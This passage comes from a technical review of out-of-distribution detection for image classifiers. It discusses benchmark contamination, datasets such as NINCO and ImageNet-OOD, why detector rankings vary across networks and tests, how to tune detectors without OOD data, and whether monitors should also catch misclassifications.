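At the usual threshold, an ideal detector would accept 95% of the Places images that contain ID objects, so its FPR95 on Places would be about 57%. Published detectors report far lower rates. SynOOD, the method that repaints ID photographs, had an FPR95 of 12.12% on Places. If it used the same subset of Places, which is the usual one, it must have rejected at least four in five of the images that show an ImageNet object. Places was also where it improved most on its predecessor, so part of that improvement may come from rejecting images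 with ImageNet objects. Someone who judges an image by its main subject could still call a photograph of the sky OOD despite a small airplane in it, but a photograph of a hayfield would be ID even by that standard, because its main subject is hay.

Removing the contaminated images from Places lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score. The contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and the difference between them look smaller.

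Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image for ID objects. They chose many classes to be difficult, so error rates on NINCO do not estimate how often a detector would fail in use. The best detector they tested, a Mahalanobis score on a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, accepted as ID 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which resemble its bagels.

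On NINCO, using the best score for each network, those trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes all performed about equally well, and most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21k did better. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in this benefit between NINCO classes that also appear in ImageNet-21k and those that don't, which counts against the suspicion that the pretrained networks succeed mainly by recognizing classes from their pretraining. But broad data alone was not enough, since four transformers pretrained with CLIP and then fine-tuned detected OOD images poorly despite being among the most accurate classifiers.

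Detection also failed on much easier inputs. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score classified every plain black, white and grey image as in-distribution, with or without the broader pretraining. A broken or covered camera could produce such images.

The contamination affects current results because OpenOOD v1.5 uses SSB-Hard as one of its two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet. If a detector ranked every truly OOD image below all ID images and scored the contaminated 41.6% like other ID images, its AUROC on SSB-Hard would be 0.584 + 0.416/2 = 0.79. Even with a perfect score on NINCO, the other dataset, its near-OOD average would be only 0.90.

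### Separating new classes from new styles

OOD images can also differ from ImageNet in framing, source or style, and a detector may react to those differences instead of the new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove these differences by taking OOD images from ImageNet-21k, which shares ImageNet's collection method. They discarded classes that contain or belong to an ImageNet class. They also discarded all living things, because the class hierarchy is inconsistent for them. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and 6 hours removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes. Six hours is only about a second per image, so some images probably still have objects from ImageNet classes in the background.

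They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows average AUROCs for six of the scores. Maximum logit uses the largest logit as the score, and ASH sets small features to zero before computing a score.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of ID classes against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
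| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ASH beat MSP by 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O but did slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD. None of the nine scores beat MSP by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD.

In the last column, the detector should accept sketches of familiar objects and reject photographs of new ones. Every score did worse than chance, and the nearest-neighbour score rated the sketch as more anomalous than the photograph in about 74% of pairs. Because the scores are so sensitive to style, success on a dataset with an unusual style is weak evidence that a detector recognizes new classes.

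Some of the sensitivity doesn't depend on training. Yang and colleagues applied the scores to five ResNet-50s with random weights, for which no input is more familiar than any other. Blurred photographs still tended to score as OOD and noisy ones as ID, while detection on ImageNet-OOD stayed near chance.

These results differ from those on NINCO, where the Mahalanobis score and ViM clearly beat MSP on a pretrained transformer. The networks differed as well as the images, which may explain the disagreement, because a score's rank depends heavily on the network.

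### No score wins everywhere

Rankings among the early detectors were unstable. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, the Mahalanobis score and ODIN, a variant of MSP that adjusts the temperature and slightly alters the input. Across 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, they found that none was inherently better than the others. They suggested that OOD detection may be too broad a problem. The worst-case theorems also suggest this, but they do not predict which score will fail on which photographs.

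In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and also found no overall winner. Four scores show how much the order changes. The networks are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
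| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Gram | 0.587 | 0.717 | 0.617 | 0.797 |

A paper that tested only on CIFAR-10 would recommend the nearest-neighbour score over ASH, while one that tested only on ImageNet would recommend ASH.

Results for outlier exposure also depend on the test. On CIFAR-10, it had the highest near-OOD AUROC of any method, at 0.948. However, the training outliers and one of the two near-OOD test sets both came from ImageNet. Their classes did not overlap, but the common source may have helped. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, with the other 800 classes as outliers, outlier exposure had only a slightly higher near-OOD AUROC than MSP (0.848 versus 0.833) and a lower far-OOD AUROC (0.890 versus 0.901).

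To isolate the effect of training, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 56 ResNet-50s trained on the same ID data, ImageNet, with different recipes, such as blending pairs of training images or training on images altered to fool the network. It tests 21 scores on eight OOD datasets in four groups: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and clothing) and synthetic.

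The group of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and score accounted for another 21%, far more than either did on its own, so a score that leads on one ResNet-50 may fall behind on another ResNet-50 trained on the same images. SCALE, which reshapes features much as ASH does, had the best average rank. That rank was 5.15, so about four other scores did better on a typical network.

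Many leading scores, including ASH and SCALE, did best or nearly best on the network trained with the original recipe. Researchers usually develop detectors on that network, and Krumpl and colleagues think the detectors have become specialized to it.

They also found that higher accuracy does not reliably mean better detection. More accurate networks tended to detect better up to the original network's accuracy of 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08, or almost no relationship. Li and colleagues had seen detection become less predictable at about the same accuracy in models that differed in architecture and pretraining data, but those differences cannot explain the result here.

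The Gram score shows how the choice of tests can affect the dispute about layers. It uses feature statistics from many layers, early to late. In OpenOOD v1.5 it did worse than MSP in all four columns of the table above, which on its own would be a reason to ignore intermediate layers. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues it was one of the strongest scores, with an average rank of 6.54. This is probably partly because two of that study's four groups contain digits, clothing and artificial images, which differ from photographs in ways that early layers can detect. The two teams may also have configured the score differently.

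The way researchers group OOD datasets can change which detection score ranks best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used distances between CLIP features to sort datasets into near, middle and far groups. For a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, eight scores statistically tied for best on far data under the usual division into near and far. With three groups, one score was best on the middle group and two others were best on the far group.

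Their method for predicting good scores from a network's features would help with this instability, but it worked well only between closely related convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet models, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length.

### Tuning on data that deployment may not offer

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as the number of neighbours k. Krumpl and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used OOD validation images to choose these settings. Zhang and colleagues kept the validation classes separate from the test classes, which is stricter than the earlier practice of tuning on the test data. For ImageNet, though, the validation images came from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the three far-OOD test sets.

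The same problem arises when a researcher picks a layer by its OOD results, or keeps a set of outliers because it improved the benchmark score. An engineer can expect the published performance only if the inputs in deployment resemble those used to make the choice.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, use the ID classes as a substitute:

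1. Set aside some ID classes at random and train a new network on the rest.
2. Treat the missing classes as OOD, repeat with other random choices, and find the detector settings that work best on average.
3. Use those settings on the original network, which trained on every class.

They compared this with tuning on random noise and on ID images with small changes designed to raise the classifier's loss. The choice of tuning data can greatly affect the result. For the nearest-neighbour score on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.638 after tuning on noise and 0.860 after tuning on held-out classes. Only k differed between the two. Tuning on the altered images gave a similar AUROC of 0.864.

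Held-out classes helped most with detectors that have several settings. PLF, for example, reshapes features with a function that has seven settings. On ImageNet-200, held-out classes gave PLF the best result on all five OOD datasets. The paper's text reports the same for the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, but its results table shows the best result on only three of the five.

Tuning PLF on held-out classes, rather than on real OOD images as OpenOOD does, raised its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.768 to 0.781 but lowered its far-OOD AUROC from 0.953 to 0.919. This makes sense because the held-out classes come from the same collection as the ID data and so resemble near-OOD inputs. Mondal and colleagues call the two kinds of tuning generally comparable, but the 3.4-point far-OOD loss is larger than the 2.1-point gap between ASH and ReAct on the same test, so it could change a ranking.

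The method also takes a lot of compute, since the ImageNet experiments required 30 additional networks. It would not work for a cat-dog classifier, which needs both of its classes. It still assumes that future OOD inputs will differ from the ID data in roughly the way the ID classes differ from each other.

### Catching wrong predictions or finding new classes

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a detector finds OOD inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, by Guérin and colleagues, proposes judging a safety monitor by whether it catches the model's wrong predictions. If a classifier is trained on cats and dogs, misclassifying a cat can do as much harm as labelling a fox "dog", even though only the fox is OOD.

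Suppose a classifier receives 900 familiar inputs, of which it mislabels 90, and 100 inputs from new classes. A perfect OOD detector flags the 100 new inputs and lets all 90 mistakes through. Another monitor flags 80 of the new inputs, 60 of the mistakes and 40 correct predictions. It is a worse OOD detector, but it lets through only 50 wrong predictions, 20 on new inputs and 30 on familiar ones, so it is the better safeguard unless false alarms are a very serious problem.

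Judging detectors this way changes the rankings again. When Yang and colleagues counted both misclassified ImageNet images and ImageNet-OOD images as inputs to reject, MSP had the highest AUROC of the nine scores, at 0.869. Maximum logit, which had been slightly ahead of MSP at detecting new classes, scored 0.841. It ranked the new objects almost exactly as MSP did, but gave higher scores to misclassified ID images. Its earlier lead had come from accepting more of those images.

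Yang and colleagues still consider detecting new classes useful in its own right, because some systems need to find new categories so they can collect data and learn them. If a monitor flags both foxes and misclassified cats without distinguishing them, an engineer can't tell from the flag whether the classifier needs a new label for foxes or better training on cats.

The measurements by Krumpl and colleagues suggest that one score will rarely be good at detecting both OOD images and the classifier's mistakes. MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions with a typical AUROC of 0.848. Its AUROC for separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images was 0.907, but this fell to 0.677 for misclassified ID images, so it often confuses misclassified familiar objects with new ones. The Gram score separated OOD images from both groups with an AUROC of 0.897, but its AUROC for finding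 the classifier's mistakes was 0.500, the same as guessing. A hospital that wants to catch misread scans and detect unfamiliar diseases would probably need both kinds of score, and a separate test for each.
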